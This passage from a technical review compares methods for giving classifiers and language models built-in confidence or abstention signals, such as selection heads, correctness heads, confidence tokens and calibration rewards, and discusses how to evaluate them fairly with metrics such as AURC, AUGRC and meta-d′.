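| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0% |

The oracle column follows from the ordinary network's full-coverage accuracy of 93.2%. At 90% coverage, the built-in head closes about a sixth of the gap to the oracle. At 70% coverage, both systems are close to the oracle, mostly because the easiest 70% of these images are very easy.

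Two later designs add an extra output to the classifier instead of a separate head. Deep Gamblers, from 2019, treats classification as a horse race in which the network can bet on the classes or keep some of its money. If p_y is the share it bets on the right class and p_0 the share it keeps, the loss is −log(o · p_y + p_0), where o is the payoff. With a payoff of 2, betting on a class is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely. Self-adaptive training, which the comparison on CIFAR-100 included, tracks a running average t of the probability the network gives to each image's correct label. Its loss is −t log p_y − (1 − t) log p_abstain, so the network learns to put more probability on abstaining for images it keeps getting wrong. In both designs, the system should abstain at inference when the extra output is high.

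A method can lower selective risk by choosing better which inputs to answer or by classifying them better. Other researchers separated the two effects by taking networks trained with such methods and replacing the selection mechanism with the classifier's own class scores, which any classifier provides. Selection improved at every coverage level on every dataset they tried, without extra computation. The special training had produced a better classifier, but the selection head selected less well than the class scores.

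*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes the same swap. These are its error rates on one dataset, each with an uncertainty of about half a point:

| Training | Selected by | 99% coverage | 95% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | class score | 9.4% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Deep Gamblers | extra output | 9.1% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| Self-adaptive | extra output | 9.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
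| Self-adaptive | class score | 9.4% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| SelectiveNet | selection head | 10.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| SelectiveNet | class score | 10.2% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| ConfidNet | correctness head | 9.2% | 8.1% | 6.9% |

At 90% coverage, selecting by class score instead of the built-in selector helped both the self-adaptive network and SelectiveNet, but the gains were at most slightly larger than the uncertainty. No special design clearly beat the ordinary network at any of these levels. All of them were far from the oracle, which could answer 90% of these cases with an error rate below half a percent. One dataset isn't conclusive, but these results don't support the idea that a selection head finds errors the class scores miss.

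### Heads that predict correctness

ConfidNet, also from 2019, separates classification from confidence estimation. It adds a second network to a classifier that has already been trained in the usual way. The second network uses the classifier's features to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the *correct* class, with squared error as the loss. This probability is a useful target because a value above one half guarantees a right answer, and a value below one over the number of classes guarantees a wrong one. At inference, when the correct class is unknown, the system uses the second network's estimate as its confidence. Since the classifier doesn't change, any improvement in selection has to come from ranking answers better by confidence. The last row of the table above shows no clear improvement, which fits the result by Gollakota and colleagues that a second head adds little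 to a well-trained classifier's own probabilities.

Such a head has more to add in language models, because their token probabilities mix facts with wording and the answer may come after thousands of tokens of reasoning. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) adds a head called Gnosis, with about five million parameters, to otherwise unchanged models. The head takes in the last layer's activations at every position and the attention maps, which record how strongly each token drew on each earlier one. It shrinks both to a fixed size, so that checking a long answer takes no more compute than checking a short one. Two small networks then summarise them, and a final layer turns the summaries into a probability that the answer is correct.

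To create the training data, the researchers had each model answer about 14,000 maths problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, then checked the answers against the key. The loss is cross-entropy, which is −log p̂ for a right answer and −log(1 − p̂) for a wrong one, where p̂ is the head's output. Generating the data and training the head cost about $25 in rented computing for the largest model, which has 20 billion parameters.

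| AUROC | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B Thinking | Qwen3 4B Instruct | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, token probability | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Trivia, Gnosis | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro, token probability | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gnosis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Competition maths, Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Base accuracy can't have changed here, so only discrimination improved. The trivia figures for the three Qwen models are above the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues collected. The advantage shrinks on MMLU-Pro, which consists of exam questions that the head never trained on. For Qwen3 1.7B, the gain over token probability is 0.24 on trivia and 0.07 on MMLU-Pro.

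Ghasemabadi and Niu overstate the head's advantage when they say it consistently outperforms large external judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged gpt-oss-20B's answers better than the head did on maths (0.92 against 0.85) and slightly better on MMLU-Pro. The head did beat a simpler probe that reads only the final answer token of Qwen3 1.7B. That probe scored 0.86 on maths, 0.71 on trivia and 0.69 on MMLU-Pro. So the earlier positions contain information about correctness that the probe did not capture.

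At an AUROC of 0.95, the bounds given earlier imply that removing four fifths of the errors would discard at most 13% of the correct answers. An oracle would discard none, but this is good by the standards of the field. However, the maths test mixes ordinary school competitions with much harder ones, so a head could score well just by recognising hard problems. The test also leaves out responses without a valid final answer.

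A head trained on Qwen3 1.7B judged answers from the 4B Thinking model nearly as well as that model's own head did, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.96 on maths and 0.86 against 0.89 on trivia. Much of what it detects must therefore be available to a model other than the one that wrote the answer.

### Special tokens

Special tokens in the model's vocabulary can also provide a confidence signal. Chuang and colleagues (2025) add two, one for confident and one for unconfident. The model answers a set of training questions, and the researchers append the confident token to its right answers and the unconfident token to its wrong ones. They then fine-tune the model to predict the appended token, leaving the wrong answers out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to repeat them. At inference, the confidence score is the probability of the confident token divided by the combined probability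 of both tokens.

Jain and colleagues (2024) instead train the model to begin each response with a token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. At inference, the operator compares the refusal token's probability with a threshold. Adjusting the threshold changes how often the model declines, without any retraining.

A token at the start can depend only on the question, while one at the end can also depend on the answer.

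Otherwise, a token placed after the answer is a correctness head with a different output layer. It is trained with the same cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true probability of being right, given what the network has computed. But fine-tuning changes the whole network. This can reorganise its features so that correctness is easier to read from them, but it can also change which questions the model gets right. Anyone who reports a gain from confidence tokens therefore has to measure full-coverage accuracy again, which isn't necessary for a head on an unchanged model.

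A token in the text can also influence what the model does next. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested this with ordinary sentences. They inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" near the end of a model's reasoning, then recorded whether the model answered alone or called a tool for help. Across nine open models and two tasks, models called the tool more often after the sentence expressing doubt than after the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But when the inserted sentence changed a model's decision, the new decision matched the model's real ability only two percentage points more often than chance. Models follow a signal of this kind without checking it, so the usefulness of a confidence token depends on the training that determines where it appears.

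### A reward for stating the true probability

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state its confidence as a number. A reward for correctness alone would not do this, because the number would make no difference to it. Damani and colleagues (2026) use a reward that is the correctness of the answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

R = C − (C − q)²

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

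p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives p² − (q − p)². The subtracted term is zero when the model reports its true chance, q = p, and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the highest average score, p². If p = 0.6, the model averages 0.36 by reporting 60% and 0.27 by claiming 90%.

The reward also needs the correctness term. With the squared error alone, a model that honestly states its probability p of being correct gets an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 at p = 0.6. It could get 0, the maximum, by giving a deliberately absurd answer and stating a confidence of zero. Under the full reward, the absurd answer still gets 0, but an honest attempt gets p² on average, which is never lower. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be correct.

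Averaged over a set of questions, p² equals a² plus the variance of p, where a is full-coverage accuracy. The variance measures discrimination, because it is larger when the model's chances of being right differ more between questions and its confidence reflects those differences. In the earlier example, where accuracy is 90% on one half of the questions and 50% on the other, a model that distinguishes the halves scores 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53, while one that states 70% for every question scores 0.49. A model that stated 100% for every question it got right and 0% for every question it got wrong would score 0.70.

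A model that can't distinguish the halves at all could also raise its reward to 0.53 by improving its accuracy from 70% to 73%. A rising reward curve therefore doesn't show whether a model has become better at judging its own answers or has simply learned more correct answers.

### What such training has achieved

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled several answers from a model to each training question and computed the share that agreed with the most common one. They converted this share into a probability by checking how often answers with that level of agreement were right. Then they fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer together with that probability, so it had no new answers to learn.

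On new questions of the same kinds, training raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC by 0.17 on average and lowered its calibration error by 0.57. On school maths problems, the AUROC rose from 0.53, near chance, to 0.76. Accuracy changed by one point, within the margin of error. Training therefore improved the model's confidence reports without making it more knowledgeable.

Steyvers and colleagues compared the trained model's confidence numbers with those it gave when asked before this training, which were poor. The training targets come from agreement among samples, so the model is trained to predict that agreement in a single pass. This avoids repeated sampling, but the training does little to teach the model anything about its errors that sampling wouldn't reveal.

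Models that had learned to rate their confidence on single questions didn't reliably improve at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training on these comparisons didn't reliably improve the ratings. Training on both tasks together improved both. The gains were smaller on medical, legal and truthfulness questions, which were outside the training subjects.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, also use agreement, but as a reward. The model writes ten answers to a question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". A second model groups the answers by meaning. A "sure" answer earns a point if its group has at least five members, and an "unsure" answer earns one if its group has fewer. A separate reward for correctness stops the model from giving the same wrong answer ten times. At inference the model answers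 once, and "unsure" counts as abstaining.

The score measures how well the trained model answers the questions that the original model got right and abstains on the rest, with 100 being perfect. The method scored between 61 and 81 across two models and four datasets. It beat every tested alternative on the three datasets not used for training, but an older method that fine-tunes on correctness labels did better on the training dataset.

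On the training dataset, the share of questions answered correctly rose after training from 48.8% to 59.4% for the Llama model and from 44.1% to 51.9% for the Qwen model. Part of the improvement on that dataset therefore comes from new knowledge or better retrieval of old knowledge.

Rewarding a model for both correct answers and accurate self-assessment has a similar side effect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) use each question twice in separate conversations, once to get the model's answer and once to ask whether it knows the answer. The model earns one point for a right answer and one for a yes or no that matches the outcome. If its chance of being right is p, a yes earns 2p points in total on average and a no always earns 1, so a yes earns more when p is above one half.

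The two responses come from separate passes through the network, which makes the reward awkward to optimize with ordinary gradient training. The researchers instead make many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, score each copy, and move the weights towards the changes that scored well.

They report discrimination as d′, the measure Kumaran and colleagues used for error detection. It rose from 0.04–0.64 in the original models to 0.89–1.02 after training. If the two distributions are bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, the later values correspond to an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.76. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.94 and 0.95 in the same test without this training.

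If we treat each yes as a decision to answer, the published figures also give coverage and selective accuracy after training:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Oracle at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 41.9% | 37.9% | 64.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 70.2% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 60.7% | 67.6% | 72.6% | 89.8% |
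| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5% | 55.6% | 53.3% | 72.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.7% | 55.6% | 58.1% | 70.1% | 95.8% |

Accuracy rose in four of the five models, by as much as 15 points. In the fifth, the smallest Qwen model, accuracy fell slightly while d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93, so the training can improve self-assessment without improving accuracy. None of the models is near the oracle. Of the questions they mark as ones they can answer, they still get between 27% and 36% wrong.

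Park and colleagues also checked whether the models had merely learned to report confidence on familiar topics. They first taught a model invented facts, and then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Its self-assessment also became more accurate on the invented facts, which were not part of the second stage. This is decent evidence that the model had learned more than which subjects are easy.

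### Labels against the model's own doubt

Most of these methods need answers labeled right or wrong at some stage. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) asked whether the labels matter in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* They computed the average log-probability of the tokens in each of a model's answers and selected the questions whose answers had the lowest averages. They then fine-tuned the model to reply "I'm not sure" to those questions and to repeat its own answer to the others. A second version used correctness labels to select the "I'm not sure" questions.

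| Model | Error rate, untrained | Error rate, with labels | Error rate, without labels | Coverage, without labels | Correct answers lost, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71% | 40% | 39% | 19% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 21% | 17% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 15% | 16% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76% | 32% | 29% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 78% |
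| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 21% | 18% | 19% | 63% |

The error rates after training are calculated only over the questions the model answered. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that fine-tuning did not change the model's underlying knowledge. Training a model to repeat its own answers teaches it no new facts, and a control model trained only in this way had about the same error rate as the untrained one.

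The confidence intervals of the two versions overlap for all six models. Asaria and colleagues rightly call this a failure to find a difference and don't claim that the methods are equal. With 700 test questions and 9% coverage, each error rate is calculated from about 63 answers, so a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

Even so, the result is a problem for the stronger version of the argument. If labels add nothing, fine-tuning only taught the model to act on a token probability it already had, and an outside program could have applied the same threshold. The method also trains the model to repeat its confident mistakes, because the token probability is high for those too. The trained models had error rates between 16% and 39% at coverage levels where an oracle would make no errors, and they gave up at least two fifths of their correct answers.

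### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge abstention training most directly, in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. A model trained to abstain has one coverage and one selective risk, while a confidence score with an adjustable threshold gives a whole curve of coverage and risk. They therefore set the threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions, and compare their selective risks.

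They then divide the result into two abilities. Let r₀ be the original model's error rate and c the coverage. The selective risk after training is

r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

G_ans is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, the model withholds answers to 30 questions, 24 of which the original model got wrong. Among the other 70, training corrected six answers and made two wrong. That leaves 40 − 4 − 24 = 12 errors among 70 answers, or 17%. The formula gives the same result: 0.571 − 0.057 − 0.343 = 0.171.

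They applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, the original model would have missed 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer. Semantic entropy, applied to the original model without any training, reached 84.6%. Token probability reached only 59.5%, so a comparison with that baseline alone would have made abstention training look much better at spotting errors. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from becoming better at answering, as the image classifiers with selection heads had. This gain, G_ans, averaged 5 points.

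Zhang and colleagues therefore propose to train the model only to answer correctly, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and to select afterwards with a separate confidence score. This accuracy training raised full-coverage accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points. The table gives the average selective risk at the coverage of each rival, with the probe fitted anew to the accuracy-trained model:

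| Rival method | Rival's risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method designed to stop models from settling on a fixed rate of abstention. Even the original model with semantic entropy did better than both. TruthRL was more competitive. Accuracy training with a probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL, each trained with a different reward for abstaining. That advantage came from the one reasoning model. On the other two models, accuracy training with a probe was slightly behind on average.

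TruthRL's coverage was also hard to control. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Changing that reward from +0.5 to −0.5 should therefore lower the model's threshold from 75% to 25%. But in eight of the nine settings, coverage varied by less than 5 points across the three rewards tested, and sometimes it moved in the wrong direction.

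The best results of this approach come near the oracle only where the questions are easy and coverage is low. On trivia, the accuracy-trained Qwen3 8B with semantic entropy answered 46% of the questions with an error rate of 2.1%, where an oracle would have made no errors. It still left unanswered at least a third of the questions it could have got right. On PopQA, which asks about both popular and obscure subjects, the accuracy-trained Qwen2.5 7B with the probe answered only 15% of the questions and got 26% of those wrong. An oracle would have made no errors at that coverage, because the model could answer at least a fifth of the questions correctly.

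These results are evidence against training the model to abstain on its own, but not against built-in signals in general. The probe in the last column of the table would be a built-in signal if a developer shipped it with the model. On the same accuracy-trained models and the same answers, the probe's average risk was 1.1 to 3.0 points lower than that of semantic entropy, which requires generating several extra answers to every question.

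## How to compare a built-in signal with an equally capable system that lacks one

Training a model to report its confidence or act on it usually also changes how many questions it gets right, as happened with most of Park and colleagues' models and with TruthRL. The most common summary score doesn't separate better ranking of answers by confidence from better answers.

### How accuracy gets into the score

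AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it by sorting the N answers from most to least confident, finding the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on up to all N, and averaging the N error rates.

A system that gets 96% of questions right but ranks its answers at random has a selective risk of 4% at every coverage, so its AURC is 0.040. A second system that gets 70% right and ranks its answers perfectly makes no errors up to 70% coverage. Its AURC is (1 − a) + a ln a, where a is its accuracy, or 0.050. Lower AURC is better, so the first system scores better even though its ranking is random.

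*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives a similar example about share prices. One model is right 95% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.95. The other is right 40% of the time, but it states 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor could make faultless decisions with the second model by ignoring every prediction at 0.4. Neither AURC nor calibration error reflects this advantage.

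Excess AURC, the gap area from earlier, still depends on accuracy, although subtracting the oracle's AURC was meant to remove that effect. For a system that ranks at random, it equals −a ln a, where a is accuracy, which gives 0.039 at 96% accuracy and 0.250 at 70%. Relative AURC divides the excess by that amount, so 0 means perfect ranking and 1 means random ranking at any accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports relative AURC, and the ratios in the earlier Gemma table are also relative AURCs.

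The table adds two systems whose score identifies half of the errors with certainty and can't tell the other half from correct answers.

| System | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | Relative AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% accurate, random ranking | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| 96% accurate, half of errors identified | 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.51 | 0.010 |
| 70% accurate, random ranking | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.150 |
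| 70% accurate, half of errors identified | 0.75 | 0.186 | 0.136 | 0.54 | 0.098 |
| 70% accurate, perfect ranking | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |

Excess AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the confidence signal. A system with 96% accuracy and random confidence scores has a much lower, and therefore better, excess AURC than a system with 70% accuracy whose signal identifies half of its errors. Relative AURC removes most of this dependence but not all of it. At 30% accuracy, a signal that identifies half of the errors would have a relative AURC of 0.64.

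AURC also weights confident mistakes heavily. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC is an error rate in which each error has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with confidence no higher than that error's. An error at the median has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. In a test of 1,000 questions, the most confident answer has a weight of about 7.5, so AURC rises by about 0.0075 if the answer key wrongly marks that answer as an error. A perfect ranker with 96% accuracy has an AURC of only 0.0008, so one wrong label of this kind would raise it about tenfold.

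Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) compared Deep Gamblers with a rival method on CIFAR-10 in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better, but it had the worse AURC because of a handful of confident errors, among 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

They propose AUGRC, the area under the *generalised* risk-coverage curve, which replaces selective risk with the share of all questions that the system both answers and gets wrong. Its value follows from AUROC and accuracy:

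AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

AUGRC is half the probability that the more confident of two randomly drawn answers is wrong. (Traub and colleagues mistakenly omit the half.) The two models in the ten-question example have the same AUGRC, 0.105, although their gap areas differed. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

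AUGRC still ranks the 96% accurate system with random confidence above the 70% accurate one with perfect confidence ranking (0.020 against 0.045, where lower is better). Traub and colleagues intend this, because a selective predictor exists to prevent undetected errors, and a system can do that by knowing more as well as by abstaining. That seems right for someone choosing a whole system to deploy. But Galil and colleagues point out that when a score depends on accuracy, nobody can tell from it whether a new method improved the confidence signal or just the answers, which a study of built-in signals has to find out.

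AUROC separates the two better, but a researcher shouldn't use it alone either. Suppose the 70% system that identifies half of its errors starts answering 20 of every 100 questions with gibberish, at the lowest possible confidence, and that it used to get all 20 right. Its AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.85 because many of its errors are now easy to spot, while its AUGRC worsens from 0.098 to 0.163. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warned that AUROC comparisons can mislead when the underlying models differ, and recommended AURC for that reason.

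If a user needs a specific accuracy, coverage at that accuracy is the most direct measure, but the result depends heavily on the target. At a target of 95%, a system with 96% accuracy and a random confidence signal can answer every question, while a system with 70% accuracy and a perfect signal can answer 74% of them. At 97%, the first system can't reliably meet the target however few questions it answers, while the second can still answer 72%.

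None of these scores accounts for how serious an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even though one makes much more serious mistakes.

AUROC, reported next to full-coverage accuracy, is the best measure of the signal, and AUGRC is the best single measure of the whole system. AURC suits a user who will accept only the most confident answers and has a clean answer key. Excess AURC is reliable only when both systems have the same accuracy.

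### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, because someone who finds a task easy is usually also better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue that AI researchers should adopt psychologists' standard correction, which comes from signal detection theory.

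The theory covers tasks with two possible stimuli, such as a positive or a negative sentence. It assumes that each kind of stimulus produces internal evidence that varies around its own mean, with the same spread for both. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d′. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and one with a d′ of 2 is right 84%. If both use their evidence perfectly when rating confidence, their AUROCs are 0.66 and 0.80. The second observer appears to have more self-knowledge only because its task was easier.

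Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the real observer's confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. Both observers above have an M-ratio of 1. If an observer has a d′ of 2 but its ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75. The ratio can exceed 1 if more evidence arrives after the choice.

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three two-way tasks, with at least 10,000 trials each. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the" that had been deleted. All the M-ratios were between 0.5 and 1, so the models used much of the available information but not all of it. On the missing-"the" task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. Its M-ratio was also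 higher, but the difference was too uncertain to count as practically meaningful.

The correction isn't perfect even where it applies. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers have recently questioned whether the M-ratio is independent of d′ and of general overconfidence. Rahnev (2025) examined the measures psychologists use and found faults in all of them. Most gave inconsistent scores when the same people took a test twice.

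The M-ratio has no meaning on open-ended questions. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" involves no pair of stimuli and no choice between two responses, so there is no d′ to divide meta-d′ by. A researcher can still get a number from the software by entering "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence. Their ratio stays close to 1 and varies mainly with how much the spread of confidence scores differs between correct and incorrect answers.

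Cacioli (2026) made this mistake in the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and corrected it in the second. The study covers 224,000 answers to open-ended trivia and search questions from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and uses average token log-probability as the confidence score. The first version compared the models by M-ratio. The second, from July 2026, dropped the ratio, and the main finding reversed direction. Cacioli also found that the old M-ratios ranked the models almost the same way as a simple measure of unequal spread (rank correlation of 0.95).

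The replacement measure was how much information confidence provides about whether an answer is correct, as a fraction of the information needed to know for certain. In the two-halves example, it would be about a sixth. In the second version, it fell steadily as accuracy rose, from 0.33 for Mistral, the least accurate model (43%), to 0.14 for Gemma 2, the most accurate (60%). Cacioli suggested at the time that a better model's remaining errors may be harder to detect.

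The third version withdrew this finding as well. The program that marked the answers was biased against long ones, which made the wordiest model look less accurate than it was. If long answers also tend to have lower token probabilities, these false errors would have made confidence look more informative than it was. With corrected marks, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80 on trivia and zero on the search questions. The marking still isn't reliable. When people checked answers that the corrected program had rejected, they found 18.4% were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

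Cacioli considers the selective prediction result safer because it measures each model's gain over its own accuracy. When the models answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about, their gains were in the same order as the informativeness of their confidence. But the possible gain also depends on a model's initial accuracy. The Llama 3 base model went from 47.8% to 74.0%, and perfect ranking would have taken it to 95.6%. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 went from 58.4% to 82.8%, out of a possible 100%. The base model gained more points, but the tuned model achieved more of its possible gain (59% versus 55%), which reverses their order. Gemma 2 achieved 47% and remains behind both.

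The correction also affects an earlier study that used the same ratio. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested how storing a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory affects its self-knowledge. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 answered the same 3,000 open-ended trivia questions in a 5-bit and a 16-bit format. Its M-ratio for arts and literature was the lowest of four subjects in the 5-bit format, at 0.61, and the highest in the 16-bit format, at 1.54. Cacioli concluded that compression rearranges the M-ratios across subjects without changing the model's underlying ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because the order of the subjects by AUROC was the same in both formats.

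Since the M-ratio isn't defined for such questions, we can't infer anything about self-knowledge from the rearrangement. The reported rank correlation of zero between the two formats is also wrong. The published ranks give −0.2, although four subjects are too few for either value to be very informative. The AUROCs are still usable, and they ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 in one format and from 0.64 to 0.68 in the other, so compression seems to have changed little.

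### Ways to match the systems

No score fully removes the effect of capability, so the comparison itself has to control for it. Several methods do this, and they isolate different effects.

The simplest method is to freeze a model's answers and score them in different ways. Accuracy then can't differ, and AUROC and AUGRC always agree on which score is better. Ghasemabadi and Niu compared their correctness head with token probability in this way. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) did the same with seven established confidence measures on frozen models that answer questions about images. This comparison isolates the scoring method, but it misses any benefit from learning to answer and to judge the answers together, which is the basis of the stronger argument for built-in signals. It can also hide a difference in supervision, because a correctness head is trained on thousands of marked answers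 and token probability requires none.

Testing the effect of confidence training requires a second copy of the base model, trained on the same questions for the same number of steps but without the confidence objective. This control matters most for methods that teach capability and confidence together. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out that such methods couple the two, because they share the same optimisation and parameters. *Confidence Before Answering* includes a suitable control, a model trained with reinforcement learning only for accuracy.

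Two training runs rarely end at the same accuracy, so even a matched comparison needs a measure that separates how well confidence ranks answers from how accurate the answers are. The control also has no trained signal, so the evaluator has to choose a confidence score for it. A weak score, such as token probability in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, makes the built-in signal look better by comparison.

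Cacioli's quantisation study had well-designed controls of this kind. One version of the model trained on 651 science examples meant to make its confidence more informative, another on the same number spread over all subjects, and a third on geography. If science training had helped only because of the extra practice, the other two versions would have improved as well. The experiment found no effect. On science questions, meta-d′ was 0.04 lower after science training than after training on all subjects, but the 95% interval ran from −0.46 to +0.42, so the experiment could have missed a large advantage. Meta-d′ was also the wrong measure for open-ended questions.

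Systems with different architectures have no common base model, so researchers can only match them on full-coverage accuracy, and systems with equal accuracy can still differ in how easy their errors are to detect. Suppose one system answers every question correctly in seven subjects and none in three others, while another gets 70% right in every subject. A confidence score based only on the subject gives the first system perfect selection and doesn't help the second. Comparing the systems within each subject would show that the difference comes from the subjects. Another option is to keep only the questions to which both systems gave the same answer, so that they share the same errors, but this leaves out the mistakes that only one of them makes.

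Adjusting statistically for accuracy won't work well either. Galil and colleagues studied 523 image classifiers and found that the relation between accuracy and AUROC depends on the architecture. In one family, the larger and more accurate networks had higher AUROCs, and in another they had lower ones, so no single correction fits both. To isolate the effect of a training method, Galil and colleagues compared only pairs of networks that were otherwise identical.

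Matching the systems on inference compute tests whether a built-in signal is worth having, which is a more practical question. Semantic entropy, a baseline in *BaseCal* (2026) and many other studies, requires extra answers to every question, while a head doesn't. With the same compute, the system with a head could generate extra samples too, and the system without one could use its samples to pick the most common answer, which may raise its accuracy. The result will depend on how much compute the systems are given. This comparison also leaves out the resources used for training and marking, which matter less the more questions the system answers.

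The last kind of match replaces the built-in signal with an outside predictor that is trained on the same right-or-wrong labels but has no access to the model's activations. If the predictor does as well, the signal doesn't depend on anything private to the model. *Confidence Before Answering* tested a small language model in this role but gave it only the question. If the built-in head also has access to the answer, the outside predictor should get it too, since otherwise the head has an advantage unrelated to the model's internals. The predictor's own knowledge also affects the comparison. A strong predictor may have learned the right answer and so detect an error that nothing in the model's activations indicates, while a weak one may do badly simply because it is weak. The fairest choice is probably a copy of the same base model.

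### One complete experiment

An experiment on built-in signals could combine most of these matches. It might start from one open model with about eight billion parameters and train several versions of it on the same questions, each with at least three random seeds:

| Version | Training | Confidence scores to test |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in signal | Reward for right answers and for accurate stated confidence | Stated confidence, and a probe fitted afterwards |
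| Accuracy control | Same questions, labels and steps; reward for right answers only | Token probability, semantic entropy, and a probe fitted afterwards |
| Shuffled control | As the built-in version, but with the labels for the confidence reward shuffled among answers | Token probability |
| Untrained base | None | As the accuracy control |
| Outside predictor | The base model, fitted to the same labels, with access to the question and answer text only | Its estimate that the answer is right |

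The shuffled control would show whether merely having to write a confidence number changes the answers. Fitting probes to the built-in version and the accuracy control would test whether the confidence objective makes correctness easier to read from the activations. If only the stated confidence improves, the training has taught the model to express a signal that was already there.

Each system should get the simple adjustment that most improves its confidence scores. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling alone raised the AUROC of most image classifiers, so omitting it from the system without a built-in signal could make the signal look better than it is.

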